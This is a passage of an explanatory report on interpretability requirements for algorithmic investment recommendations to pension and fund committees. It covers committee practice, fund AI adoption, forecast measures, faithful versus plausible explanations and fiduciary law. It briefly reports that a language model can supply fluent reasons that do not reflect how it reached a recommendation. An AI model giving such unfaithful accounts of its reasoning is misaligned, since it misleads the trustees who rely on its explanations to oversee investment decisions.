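# Interpretability requirements for algorithmic investment recommendations in committee decisions

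## How investment committees decide and where models come in

An investment committee decides how an institution invests its money, or advises the board that decides. Pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds and many asset management firms have one, and company boards do similar work when they approve an acquisition. Staff, outside consultants and fund managers bring proposals to the committee, whose members seldom look for investments themselves.

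Some of those proposals now rest on the output of statistical models and language models. An inspectable model is simple enough, or structured enough, that a person can trace how its inputs produce its output. Nobody on the committee can do this with an opaque model, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. Interpretability requirements, set by law, a regulator or the committee itself, specify what somebody must be able to explain about the model, and to whom, before any money is invested.

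Almost every large asset owner (an institution that invests its own money, such as a pension plan) has an investment committee, while many asset managers, who invest for clients, do not. *Investment Committees* (Scherer, 2026) attributes the difference partly to how many portfolios each runs. If a manager puts every client into one committee portfolio, they all gain or lose in the same year, and a bad year can put the firm out of business. An owner has only one portfolio anyway, so it loses nothing by pooling several people's partly informed views. Owners also face political pressure, because pensioners cannot take their money elsewhere, and auditors and journalists want to know who approved the loss after a bad year. Scherer, who works for Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, doubts that committee discussion pools views well but thinks owners will have committees regardless.

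The relationship between the investment committee and the board varies from fund to fund. The Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund's *Investment Committee Charter* has the board's president appoint at least six trustees to the committee each year and requires five to be physically present for a quorum. At CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, the committee consists of the whole board, and the *Delegation Resolution* put to the board in March 2026 lets the committee make final decisions. At LACERS, the pension fund for Los Angeles city employees, the *Investment Committee Charter* (2026) has the committee make recommendations and the board act on them.

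Below the committee, a chief investment officer runs a staff of analysts and portfolio managers, who buy and sell within limits that the committee or board sets. The CalPERS committee, for instance, sets the target rate of return and the benchmarks. It also sets the criteria for which information it reviews, so it has some say over how much it hears about a model that its staff use.

### From the paper to the minutes

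Investment committees can have a lot to read for a short meeting. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System's *Investment Committee* (2026), the packet for a meeting of an hour and a quarter, runs to 309 pages. Each proposal gets a paragraph in the executive summary and a longer paper behind it. One paragraph covers a fund that buys other investors' stakes in real estate partnerships. It gives the manager's history, the fund's target return of 13% to 16% a year after fees, and the 16% average that the pension system earned on three earlier funds in the series. The consultant, Aon, recommends investing up to $75 million, and staff agree.

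The minutes of the April meeting, in the same packet, show how the committee then voted. In 65 minutes it approved up to $500 million for one private credit partnership, up to $300 million for another, and up to $50 million for each of two private equity funds. The steps were nearly the same each time: the executive director reported that staff concurred, one member moved approval, another seconded, and the committee voted unanimously by roll call. The minutes give no reason for any of the four votes. Members may well have asked questions that nobody wrote down, and IMRF's staff also keep minutes as a summary rather than a transcript. Anyone who later wants to know why the committee acted therefore has to rely on the written materials prepared for the meeting. The reasons put before a committee on the record are its stated rationale, and in Arkansas staff and consultants had written nearly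 all of it before the meeting opened.

After the Arkansas committee votes, its approvals go to the full board for adoption, and then the terms are negotiated. One of the two private equity commitments was authorised on April 6 and closed on April 30.

### Predictions, recommendations and the models behind them

The real estate proposal involves a prediction, a recommendation and a decision, which are easily confused. The prediction, here the manager's own target, is that the fund will return 13% to 16% a year. The recommendation is that the pension system invest up to $75 million. The decision is what the committee and the board then do. A recommendation can be bad even when the prediction behind it is good, because it also depends on what the institution already owns. At the end of 2025, the Arkansas system held 12.6% of its assets in private equity, above its 12% target, so even an excellent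 forecast for another buyout fund would not settle whether to invest in it. If a model produces only predictions, a person or another rule must still turn them into recommendations.

Recommendations come in four main kinds. Asset allocation divides the whole fund among shares, bonds, property and other assets. It rests on forecasts for entire markets, and a committee may revisit it only every few years. A security ranking orders hundreds or thousands of shares from most to least attractive. Pension fund committees rarely see one because staff or outside managers act on it, but an asset manager's committee may pick shares from it directly. Manager selection, which is routine at US public funds, involves hiring or dismissing a firm that picks investments for the fund. Approval of a single deal is the narrowest kind. The June packet in Arkansas has one such recommendation for a promissory note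 of up to $10 million to a single company, and another for an extra $163,000 in a business the system already partly owns.

The models behind these proposals also fall into four broad types. A linear score multiplies each fact about an investment by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation by hand. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the price below twelve times earnings? did profits grow last year?) that ends in a forecast. One small tree is easy to follow, but practitioners usually combine hundreds of them into an ensemble, which is too many for a person to follow. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function at each layer, which lets it capture interactions that a linear score misses. It has thousands or millions of weights, and they have no meaning individually.

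A language model is also a neural network, a very large one trained to continue text. Unlike the others, it can give a committee a recommendation together with a page of fluent reasons, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the recommendation.

A model can be opaque because it is complex or because its vendor will not disclose how it works. Even a ten-line linear score is opaque to the committee if the vendor sells the forecast but withholds the weights.

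### What funds were doing with models in 2026

Large funds mostly describe using AI models before the recommendation is made. Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund, and about half of its 700 employees write their own tools with Anthropic's language model Claude, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026). They use the tools to monitor the 7,000 companies the fund owns, prepare for meetings and rehearse negotiations. Fund officials expect to let AI systems make some investment decisions under supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors. The exception is the timing of trades, where AI analysis already helps to cut transaction costs.

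Two other sovereign funds have brought language models closer to the committee's deliberations. Mubadala, in Abu Dhabi, describes its system MAIA as an "AI member" of its investment committee. Its deputy chief executive, Waleed Al Muhairi, said in The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests* (2026) that MAIA summarises proposals, checks whether a valuation is plausible and presents the case against the deal. He thinks it has more than paid for itself, though he gave no figures and added that it does not get everything right. Singapore's GIC has a tool it calls a Virtual Investment Committee. Staff upload the documents on a proposed deal, and about an hour later the tool returns a summary of the main issues and questions to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking* (2025).

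Aware Super, Australia's second-largest retirement fund, consolidated its investment data before expanding its use of AI. In February Aware Super (2026) announced a new investment structure built around a single system that holds listed and unlisted assets, internal and external mandates, and live figures on exposure and liquidity. The last phase was BlackRock's Aladdin platform, which the fund says replaced older systems and manual processes with one set of data, risk and portfolio tools. By November the fund was integrating AI across both public and private assets, according to *Aware Super ramps up AI adoption across A$248bn portfolio* (Shperlik, 2026). In Thinking Ahead Institute's *Fireside chat charting AI in the investment industry with Aware Super*, the chief investment officer, Simon Warner, presented AI as a way to strengthen decision-making, not replace it. The chief executive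 of State Super, another Australian fund, describes a more limited role for AI, valuing it for testing patterns of risk and correlation "rather than in delivering explicit investment outcomes".

Evidence conflicts on whether US public pension funds use AI in investment work. NCPERS, their trade association, questioned 33 senior pension professionals for *AI Adoption and Strategy in Public Pension Administration* (2026) and concluded that funds were not yet using AI in investment functions. Half of the respondents treated AI output as one input among several, and another 46% used it only to surface information, never to recommend. But in NCPERS's larger *Public Retirement Systems Study* from the same year, which covered 149 systems, 26.6% reported using AI for "enhanced data modeling for investment opportunities", up almost 24 percentage points in a year. Chief Investment Officer reported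 that figure in an August 2026 trade-press article, *U.S. Public Pension Funds Consider AI for Productivity Uses*. Kim (2026), in *How Public Pension Systems Are Using Artificial Intelligence in 2026*, put the share using AI for any purpose at just over 35%.

The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and in a sample of 33 one person changes the result by three percentage points. Many funds may also model data with AI without calling that an investment function. The larger survey is probably the better guide to how many funds have such tools, and the smaller one to how much the tools influence decisions. The smaller survey also found limited checking of AI tools. Although 69% of respondents had a human review AI output before acting on it, independent validation of the model was among the least common practices, and 63% named a lack of in-house expertise as a barrier.

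Models also reach pension committees through the asset managers they hire. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart*, a column from November 2026, cites a survey of 131 asset managers by the consultancy Mercer. In the survey, 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, and 69% reported gains in efficiency, but only 8% reported better returns or lower volatility. A committee that hires one of these firms accepts all of the model's recommendations without voting on them individually.

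### How to tell a good forecast from a poor one

Any model can fit the past if its builder gives it enough freedom, so the test that counts is how well it forecasts out of sample, on data the builder did not use. For example, someone might fit a model to returns from 1990 to 2014, freeze it, and compare its forecasts with actual returns from 2015 onwards.

The usual score for such a comparison is the out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains:

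$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - f_t)^2}{\sum (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the actual return in month $t$, $f_t$ is the model's forecast, and $b_t$ is a naive forecast, such as the average of all earlier returns. If the squared errors over 120 months add up to 2,400 for the naive forecast and 2,376 for the model, the R² is 1 − 2,376/2,400, or 1%. The R² is negative when the model does worse than the naive forecast, which happens often.

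Explaining one percent of the variation in monthly returns is about as good as forecasts get, and many respectable ones explain less. In the example above, the typical monthly error falls from 4.47 percentage points to 4.45, a difference too small to see on a chart. Prices already reflect most of what investors know, so they move mainly on news that nobody has yet. When someone finds a pattern, other investors trade on it and it gradually disappears. The record is also short, since fifty years of history contain only 600 months, and the economy and the rules of the market kept changing during that time.

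A forecast this weak can still make money, and two other measures compare the return with the risk taken. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that excess return. A portfolio that earns 8% a year when government bills pay 3%, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of (8 − 3)/10 = 0.5. The information ratio uses a benchmark, such as a market index, instead of the risk-free rate. If a fund beats its index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, and that gap has a volatility of 4 points, the ratio is 0.25.

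Scherer converts information ratios into the chance of beating the benchmark in a given year with the formula $p = \Phi(IR)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a ratio of zero the chance is 50%, and at 0.2 it is about 58%. An investor can improve on a small edge by spreading it over many separate bets. Pooling ten independent views of that quality multiplies the ratio by the square root of ten, to 0.63, which raises the chance to about 74%. Real analysts read the same news and their views overlap, so the true gain is smaller.

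### Two forecasts for one share

A committee deciding on a single purchase has no such spread. Suppose it must decide whether to buy one company's shares and has two forecasts for the coming year.

The first comes from an inspectable model, a linear score with three inputs. Each input measures how many standard deviations the company is above the average company. The weights are 0.5 for cheapness, 0.4 for profitability and 0.6 for recent price momentum. This company scores 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the model forecasts a return of 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5% above the benchmark. Every committee member can follow the calculation line by line and object to any part of it.

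The second forecast comes from an opaque model, a neural network with several hundred inputs. It predicts a return 3% above the benchmark, but nobody in the room can trace how it reached that figure.

A committee might well buy on the second forecast and pass on the first, although the two imply similar chances of beating the benchmark. If the share's return relative to the benchmark has a volatility of 25% a year, which is ordinary for one company, Scherer's formula gives a 52% chance on the first forecast and 55% on the second, even if the committee takes both at face value. The larger forecast is not necessarily more accurate. To prefer it, the committee would need to know how each model has performed out of sample, and whether being able to read the first model is worth giving up as much as 1.5 percentage points of expected return.

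## What a stated rationale consists of

Suppose the committee leans towards buying the share, and a member asks staff for the reason. Staff could answer that two-thirds of the linear score's forecast comes from the share's cheapness. They could say that cheap shares tend to earn more because investors want extra return for holding troubled companies. They could also say that the model has beaten a naive forecast in the ten years since its builders froze it, or that the purchase would bring the holding to 1% of the fund, below a limit of 2%. These are different claims and need different evidence, though people call each of them "the reason for the recommendation".

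A stated rationale has four parts, any one of which can hold when the other three fail. The drivers are the inputs that produced the model's output and how they combined. The economic story explains why the investment should earn a return, for example as payment for bearing risk or because other investors make mistakes. The case for reliance is the evidence that this model's forecasts are good enough to act on. The case for fit is the argument that the action suits this particular institution.

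| Claim | Question it answers | Evidence that would support it | A case where only this claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Which inputs produced this output, and how? | The calculation itself, or reruns of the model with one input changed | Anyone can redo a linear score's sum, but its weights fit past noise, nobody can say why the share should pay, and the purchase would exceed the fund's limit |
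| Economic story | Why should this investment earn a return? | Who pays the return, and why they will go on paying it | Investors earn extra for tying up money in private loans, but the model did not use this, it has no record, and the pension plan needs its cash next year |
| Reliance | Why act on this model's forecasts? | Out-of-sample tests, the record in live use, independent checks of data and code | A vendor's secret model has forecast well for years, nobody at the fund knows why, and it now recommends a country that the mandate excludes |
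| Fit | Why should this institution do this now? | The mandate, risk limits, cash needs and current holdings | An untested model recommends a small, permitted purchase because of a data error that staff have not noticed, and there is no economic story |

Evidence that a model can be relied on applies only to the use that was tested. A model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been deadly. A default model could mislead a lender in the same way. It might rate a group of companies as safe because their lenders always extend their loans, which would not help a lender decide whether to extend one.

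### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person hearing it. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adopt the view that a valuable explanation must be both intelligible to people and accurate about the model's behaviour. Committee members can judge whether an explanation is intelligible by reading the committee paper, but checking its accuracy requires access to the model.

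The basic way to check an explanation is to change the input it names and run the model again. If the example company's cheapness score were average, 0 instead of 2.0, the linear forecast would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%, so cheapness is the main driver. Staff can run the same check on the neural network. If they have told the committee that its 3% forecast rests on cheapness, but the forecast stays near 3% when they set the score to 0, the explanation is probably false.

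An unfaithful explanation can go unnoticed for a long time when inputs are correlated. For example, cheap companies are often small. If the network responds to size, an explanation based on cheapness will match most of its forecasts but fail for a large cheap company.

Even a faithful explanation can offer only so much. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of an image classifier that relies on a feature built from the seventh power of one pixel's value, the inverse cube of another's and the cube root of a third's. Somebody could write the formula down, but people have no word for what it describes. Any account in ordinary language would be an approximation, and they argue that nobody could verify whether it was faithful.

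### Good reasons attached to bad recommendations

A faithful explanation does not make a forecast more accurate. Every member can check the linear score's sum, but that check doesn't show whether 0.5 was the right weight for cheapness. If the builder chose the weights by trying thousands of combinations on old data, the model may be useless for forecasting even though the committee can see exactly how it works.

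A rationale can also make economic sense without describing the model that made the forecast. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the professional body CFA Institute, includes an example by James Tait, who trained an ensemble of decision trees on 218 shares over 100 months from February 2008 and analysed it with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. A high price relative to the company's book value typically raised the predicted return. The usual rationale for value investing is that shares with a low price relative to book value earn more. Even if that is true, anyone who used it to explain this model's picks would have reversed the typical effect of the ratio on its predictions.

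One way to prevent the mismatch is to build the rationale into the calculation. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) describes a neural network that first estimates what analysts collectively expect of each company, using nine measures such as revisions to earnings forecasts. A linear formula then predicts returns from those estimates alone. Staff can therefore see which analyst expectations a forecast rests on, although a neural network still produces the estimates.

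The most dangerous case is probably a broken model with a persuasive memo. Suppose a data feed converts a Japanese company's share price into dollars but leaves its earnings in yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, a price of 15 times earnings becomes 0.1 times earnings, and the model ranks the company as an exceptional bargain. An analyst who has to write up the recommendation finds a loyal customer base, low debt and capable managers. These findings may be true and the memo well argued, but they didn't produce the recommendation. One sentence accurately stating that the forecast rests on a price of 0.1 times earnings would have exposed the mistake at once. Wilson notes that people often ask for an explanation when something violates their expectations, so a memo that makes the purchase look ordinary also makes the committee less likely to ask for one.

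### An oracle and a long record

If an oracle's forecasts were always right but came without reasons, a committee that knew this would lose nothing by acting without an explanation. Learning the drivers or the economic story might satisfy the committee's curiosity but could not improve the forecasts. The committee would still have to decide whether an investment suited the investor's needs. For example, if the oracle forecast that a property fund would return 15% a year for ten years, the committee would have to ask whether a pension plan could lock up money it needed to pay next year's pensions.

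No committee can know that it has an oracle, though. It sees only a track record, and among 1,024 forecasters who guess by tossing coins, on average one will be right ten times in a row. Even a record that isn't due to luck may depend on conditions that have since ended. Suppose an opaque model has beaten its benchmark for fifteen years while interest rates fell. If staff know that it favours heavily indebted companies, they can ask what will happen when rates rise. Otherwise they have only the record, which includes no period of rising rates. Kim and colleagues raise this worry about stock-return models, calling it "Clever Hans" after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. Such a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason and then does poorly in practice.

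The drivers and the economic story therefore matter to a committee mainly as evidence about whether it can rely on a recommendation, and they matter less where testing is strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Requiring an explanation before using a treatment would have kept useful drugs from patients without preventing the harmful surgery. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate in medicine, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that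 lacks an explanation.

An investment committee cannot rely on testing as much as medicine can. Drug researchers can compare thousands of treated patients with a control group, but investors have only one short history to test on. A faithful account of what drove a recommendation is therefore more valuable to a committee than it would be in a hospital. The same may not be true of an economic explanation of why an investment should pay, because such theories come largely from that same short history.

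### Explanation, justification, transparency and auditability

Policies on the use of models often call for all of these at once without distinguishing them. An explanation describes how an output came about, so it covers the drivers. A justification gives grounds for acting on the output, and it needs at least reliance and fit. In the Japanese example, the full explanation is that a data feed mixed up two currencies, which is no reason to act on the output.

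Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can see the model, its data and its development. A vendor could disclose all of this, including a million network weights, without explaining anything to a trustee. Auditability means that an independent person can later establish which version of the model ran, on what data, and who approved the result. An opaque model can be auditable if staff keep enough records to run it again and get the same result.

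In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) distinguish performance audits, which check initially and on an ongoing basis whether a system works properly, from accreditation audits, which establish only that it has the right credentials. They would accept accreditation alone for web search rankings, but want both for sensitive decisions such as parole. A committee that relies on a vendor's reputation has at most checked the system's credentials.

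### Explainable to whom?

An explanation that suits one reader can be useless to another. CFA Institute's summary of *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) lists what six groups need from an explanation. Regulators and compliance officers need traceable documents and fairness measures. Internal auditors need to compare the system with how people reason about the same work. Risk managers need stress tests, and data scientists need enough detail to debug and tune the model. Traders and portfolio managers want a fast visual breakdown of what moved their exposures. Retail customers need a short, plain account they can act on.

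The investment committee is not among the six, and its needs differ from all of theirs. Unlike a trader, who may have seconds to react, a committee has days to read and then commits money for years. It therefore has little need for speed, but it does need to know what would have to change for the forecast to fail, and who would notice. A data scientist needs to know how a model behaves across thousands of cases so that she can repair it, but committee members choose whether to approve, refuse, reduce the amount or ask for more work, and an explanation helps them only if it bears on that choice.

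For the neural network's 3% forecast, staff could compare the network's out-of-sample record with the linear score's and say what they know about why the two forecasts differ. They could show how the purchase would change the whole fund's risk and how much the fund would lose if the forecast is wrong. They could name whoever tested the model, say whether that person also built it, and commit in advance to the conditions under which they would stop using it. Committee members could follow this without understanding neural networks. It would also give auditors and later trustees a record of the reasons, which the Arkansas minutes did not provide.

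Wilson distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that people designed and governed a model properly, from outcome-based explanations, which give the reasons for one particular output. She associates process-based explanations mainly with developers and outcome-based ones with end users. Committee members have the technical knowledge of end users, but they need evidence about process more than the reasons for any one trade, because they may approve a model or an outside manager once and then rely on thousands of its recommendations.

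### The double-standard objection

Human managers are opaque too. A manager who says she sold a share because of its debt may really have disliked the chief executive, and she may not know it herself. Psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made. Young (2022) reports the view of Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object to unexplained algorithms, but not to unexplained human decisions, because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

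Zerilli and colleagues use this to argue against asking more of algorithms than of people. People usually accept a few sentences naming the main considerations behind someone's decision. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks for an account of her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give the same kind of reasons, such as which factors counted most and what would have changed the result, and that the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm is deciding. They object to the kind of rule a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018, which would let regulators require more transparent AI in fields such as finance "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be right if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than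 people.

They also doubt that making committee members justify themselves to one another solves the problem. In one experiment, people waiting to use a photocopier were more willing to let someone cut in who said "because I have to make copies" than someone who gave no reason, although the stated reason explained nothing. They admit that a photocopier queue differs from a board meeting, so the experiment is weak evidence about committees.

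A common reply is that a committee can hold a human manager liable and dismiss her. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, whereas a machine has no motives to correct. But the vendor wants to sell the model, and the staff who built it want the fund to keep using it. The committee can hold these people to account too, so the reply better supports naming someone responsible for the model than making the model interpretable. Dismissal is also a slow remedy, because three years of underperformance is weak evidence that either a manager or a model lacks skill. Scherer's formula, extended to three independent years, implies that a manager or model with a true information ratio of 0.2 will trail its benchmark about 36% of the time, against 50% for one with no skill.

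Being able to question a manager matters more. She can take account of something that is not in any dataset, such as a lawsuit that began yesterday, and she can say what would change her mind. She may invent her answers, but giving them also commits her to them. When people later chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one psychologists had tricked them into defending. Similarly, a committee can hold a manager to her statement that she sells when debt gets too high, whereas an explanation computed for a neural network does not affect the network's next forecast. However, staff can change one input to a model and run it again, which they cannot do with a manager's hunch.

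Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard by arguing that some faults are visible only in the design. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. One could say that the plane's stability system pushed the nose down because it "believed" the nose was too high. People explain one another's actions this way, but the explanation doesn't help prevent another crash, because the fault was a design that relied heavily on a single sensor. The yen error is the same type of fault. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can inspect or change a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this makes people more responsible for what algorithms do.

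Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in AI. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so their hidden processes go wrong in familiar ways, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill offers no measurements to support this, and many human managers have also failed in ways their clients didn't expect. Still, a committee has decades of experience with overconfident stock pickers and very little with the failures of a recently retrained network.

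The objection is strongest against requiring staff to trace every step inside a model when the alternative is a human manager whose judgement nobody can trace either. It does not show that committees should accept fluent reasons from models because they already accept them from people. Committees could remove the inconsistency just as well by asking human managers for the evidence they would want from a model, starting with forecasts recorded before the results were known.

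## Whether fiduciary law and regulators require an explanation

Pension trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, which means that the law binds them to act with care and loyalty for someone else. If they buy on the neural network's 3% forecast and lose money, the people they act for may sue. The committee will then have to defend a decision that rested on a calculation nobody could trace. One argument holds that it would have no defence:

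1. A fiduciary must act prudently.
2. Courts judge prudence by how the fiduciary reached the decision, not by how the investment turned out.
3. A prudent process requires reasons that the fiduciary understood.
4. An opaque model supplies no such reasons.
5. A fiduciary who acts on an opaque model's recommendation therefore breaches the duty of prudence.

American law clearly requires fiduciaries to act prudently and judges their prudence by how they make decisions. It also expects them to have reasons they understand. But these can be reasons for relying on a model, which staff can often supply even when nobody can follow the model's calculations.

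### Judging the decision and not the result

A state version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law, governs most private trusts in the United States. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, traces the Act's standard to an 1830 Massachusetts decision that trustees should invest as prudent people manage their own affairs. For more than 160 years, trustees generally had to defend each investment separately. Section 2 of the Act now requires reasonable care, skill and caution, and a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, but courts assess the portfolio as a whole. A trustee who uses a model to pick 300 shares can therefore defend the strategy without defending every purchase.

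The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers company pension plans and 401(k) accounts. It requires fiduciaries to act with the care of a prudent person "familiar with such matters", so inexperience is no excuse. ERISA exempts public funds such as CalPERS and the Arkansas system, which are subject to state laws that often use similar wording.

Under section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a court judges a trustee on the facts at the time of the decision, not by hindsight. Texas Property Code's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* and the Wisconsin Legislature's version contain the rule in nearly identical words. New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* adds that a trustee's failure to match an index is not evidence of a breach. Courts apply the same principle under ERISA. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment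 Alternatives* (2026), a proposed rule for retirement plans, collects their decisions, including a 1990 ruling that the duty "requires prudence, not prescience".

The court will look at what the committee learned and did before the vote. A later rise or fall in the company's shares doesn't prove whether the committee was prudent. An explanation that staff compute for the trial comes too late, and minutes like those in Arkansas would be of little help.

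The federal regulation on investment duties, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a fiduciary to give "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts and then act accordingly, so paperwork alone is not enough. A committee that commissioned a careful test of the network, learned that the network had failed it and bought the shares anyway would have a poor defence, even with complete records.

### What a fiduciary has to understand

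In a 1996 letter about pension plans that invest in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), the Department of Labor warned that some derivatives require more sophistication than other investments. Before investing in a derivative, fiduciaries must get enough information to understand it, including, where appropriate, simulations of how it would perform in different markets.

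The 1996 letter is about understanding an investment, not the model that recommends it. A committee may not know why a neural network picked a particular ordinary share, but every member knows what a share is. A linear score that anyone can check might instead recommend a structured note, a debt whose payout follows a complicated formula, that no member understands. Under the letter, the committee would have more trouble defending the note than the share.

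A newer Department of Labor rule addresses complexity directly, but only for the funds that 401(k) and similar plans offer their members. Under the March 2026 proposal, a fiduciary would have to decide whether it had the skills, knowledge, experience and capacity to understand a fund well enough, or whether it needed a qualified adviser's help. Almazora (2026) reports in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments* that the Department made the rule final on December 8. Complexity remains one of six factors, along with performance, fees, liquidity, valuation and the choice of benchmark. A fiduciary who considers all six, makes a reasonable judgment and acts on it will have met the duty of prudence, and courts are to defer to that judgment. Following this process is optional, and the rule takes effect 65 days after publication.

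Almazora reports that the Department moved its detailed examples out of the rule's text because commenters feared that plaintiffs would treat them as a checklist. Three examples from the March version still indicate how much understanding officials had in mind:

- An independent adviser builds a custom benchmark for a fund that includes private equity. The fiduciary must read, critically review and understand the adviser's written explanation, but need not know more about building benchmarks than the adviser does. The Department found this prudent.
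- A company's chief financial officer adds a service that tailors a portfolio to each worker's finances. He doesn't understand its design, so he gives it only the workers' ages. He could have avoided the mistake without tracing a single calculation if he had known which inputs the service needed.
- A private fund buys assets from another fund under the same manager, who values them with a proprietary method and supplies the inputs too. The Department concluded that these facts did not establish prudence, because nobody independent had checked the price.

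In the private fund example, the conflict of interest was a bigger problem than the secrecy. A vendor that reports its own model's accuracy on data it selected has a similar conflict. A committee can address this by having someone else test the model.

Courts have also rejected uncritical reliance on experts. In *Donovan v. Cunningham*, a federal appeals decision from 1983, the fiduciaries of an employee share plan bought company stock based on an appraisal that was more than a year old. The court found a breach because the fiduciaries had not considered whether the appraisal's assumptions still held. They could have checked those assumptions without redoing the appraiser's calculations.

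A committee that uses the neural network can make the equivalent checks on the network's data, its out-of-sample record and whatever has changed since the last test. These checks are part of the case for relying on the network. The authorities above mostly deal with that part of a stated rationale and with fit.

The argument against opaque models therefore succeeds only where staff can offer nothing of this kind, for instance because a vendor withholds both its method and its test results. But none of these authorities concerns machine learning, so a court could still demand more, particularly from a committee that had invested a large part of the fund on the basis of one forecast.

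### Whether software can be a trustee's agent

A trustee might avoid the problem by delegating the decision. Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act lets trustees delegate investment functions if they use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing what the agent does. Palkowski argues that the agent can be an AI system. The Act doesn't define "agent", and he found no state or federal statute that bars AI systems from the role. In cases such as Ohio's *O'Neill v. O'Neill*, courts examined how the trustee chose and supervised the agent and paid little attention to the agent's characteristics.

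The same tasks would apply to an AI system. Before selecting one, Palkowski would have trustees examine its record, data sources, methods and risk controls, along with the vendor's expertise and conflicts of interest. They would then specify which assets it may trade and how much risk it may take, and reserve decisions such as a change of objectives for themselves. They would monitor updates to the model as well as its returns, because a system that keeps learning may change after they approve it. For example, a trustee might let the system invest up to 5% of the trust in listed shares, with no holding above 0.5%, and suspend it whenever the vendor retrains it.

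Palkowski concedes that the opacity of many AI systems may make it harder for trustees to show that they selected one prudently. On his reading, then, the lack of an explanation weakens the trustee's evidence but does not make the delegation unlawful.

The main objection to treating software as an agent comes from the rest of section 9. An agent who accepts a delegated function owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. California Globe's *California Uniform Prudent Investor Act* describes the same duty in that state's version. A trustee who delegated properly is not responsible for the agent's decisions, as a Pennsylvania court confirmed in *In re Estate of Cooper*. Beneficiaries who lose their claim against the trustee therefore gain one against the agent. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, and it has no money to pay damages. If it counted as an agent, a careful trustee would escape liability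 and the beneficiaries would have nobody to sue.

This objection seems right, and the missing definition of "agent" does not resolve it. In other settings, courts have been unwilling to treat software as a separate party. Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this suggestion remarkable and ordered Air Canada to pay. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore dispute over an algorithmic trading system, the judge considered what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the relevant code. In both cases the judges looked for a person or company behind the program, but neither case settles the law of trusts, since the first was a small consumer claim and the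 second a dispute about mistake in contract.

Trustees can still use such a system in two ways. They can delegate to the firm that runs it, if the firm accepts the role and its duty of care, or they can treat the software as a tool and keep full responsibility for the decision. Palkowski's conclusion describes AI systems both as permissible agents and as tools, but only the second description fits all of section 9. His advice on selection, limits and monitoring is still sound for a tool, though the trustee loses the protection from liability.

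### Directors and the $55 share price

Company directors get more protection than trustees. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, a plaintiff who says that directors were uninformed must show gross negligence.

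The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, lost this protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share. The board approved the sale at a meeting of about two hours, after he spoke for 20 minutes and without a written valuation. Nobody asked how he had arrived at the price. He had calculated whether a buyer could repay the purchase debt out of the company's cash flow, not estimated the company's value. The shares had been trading below $40, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that a large premium did not by itself make the directors informed.

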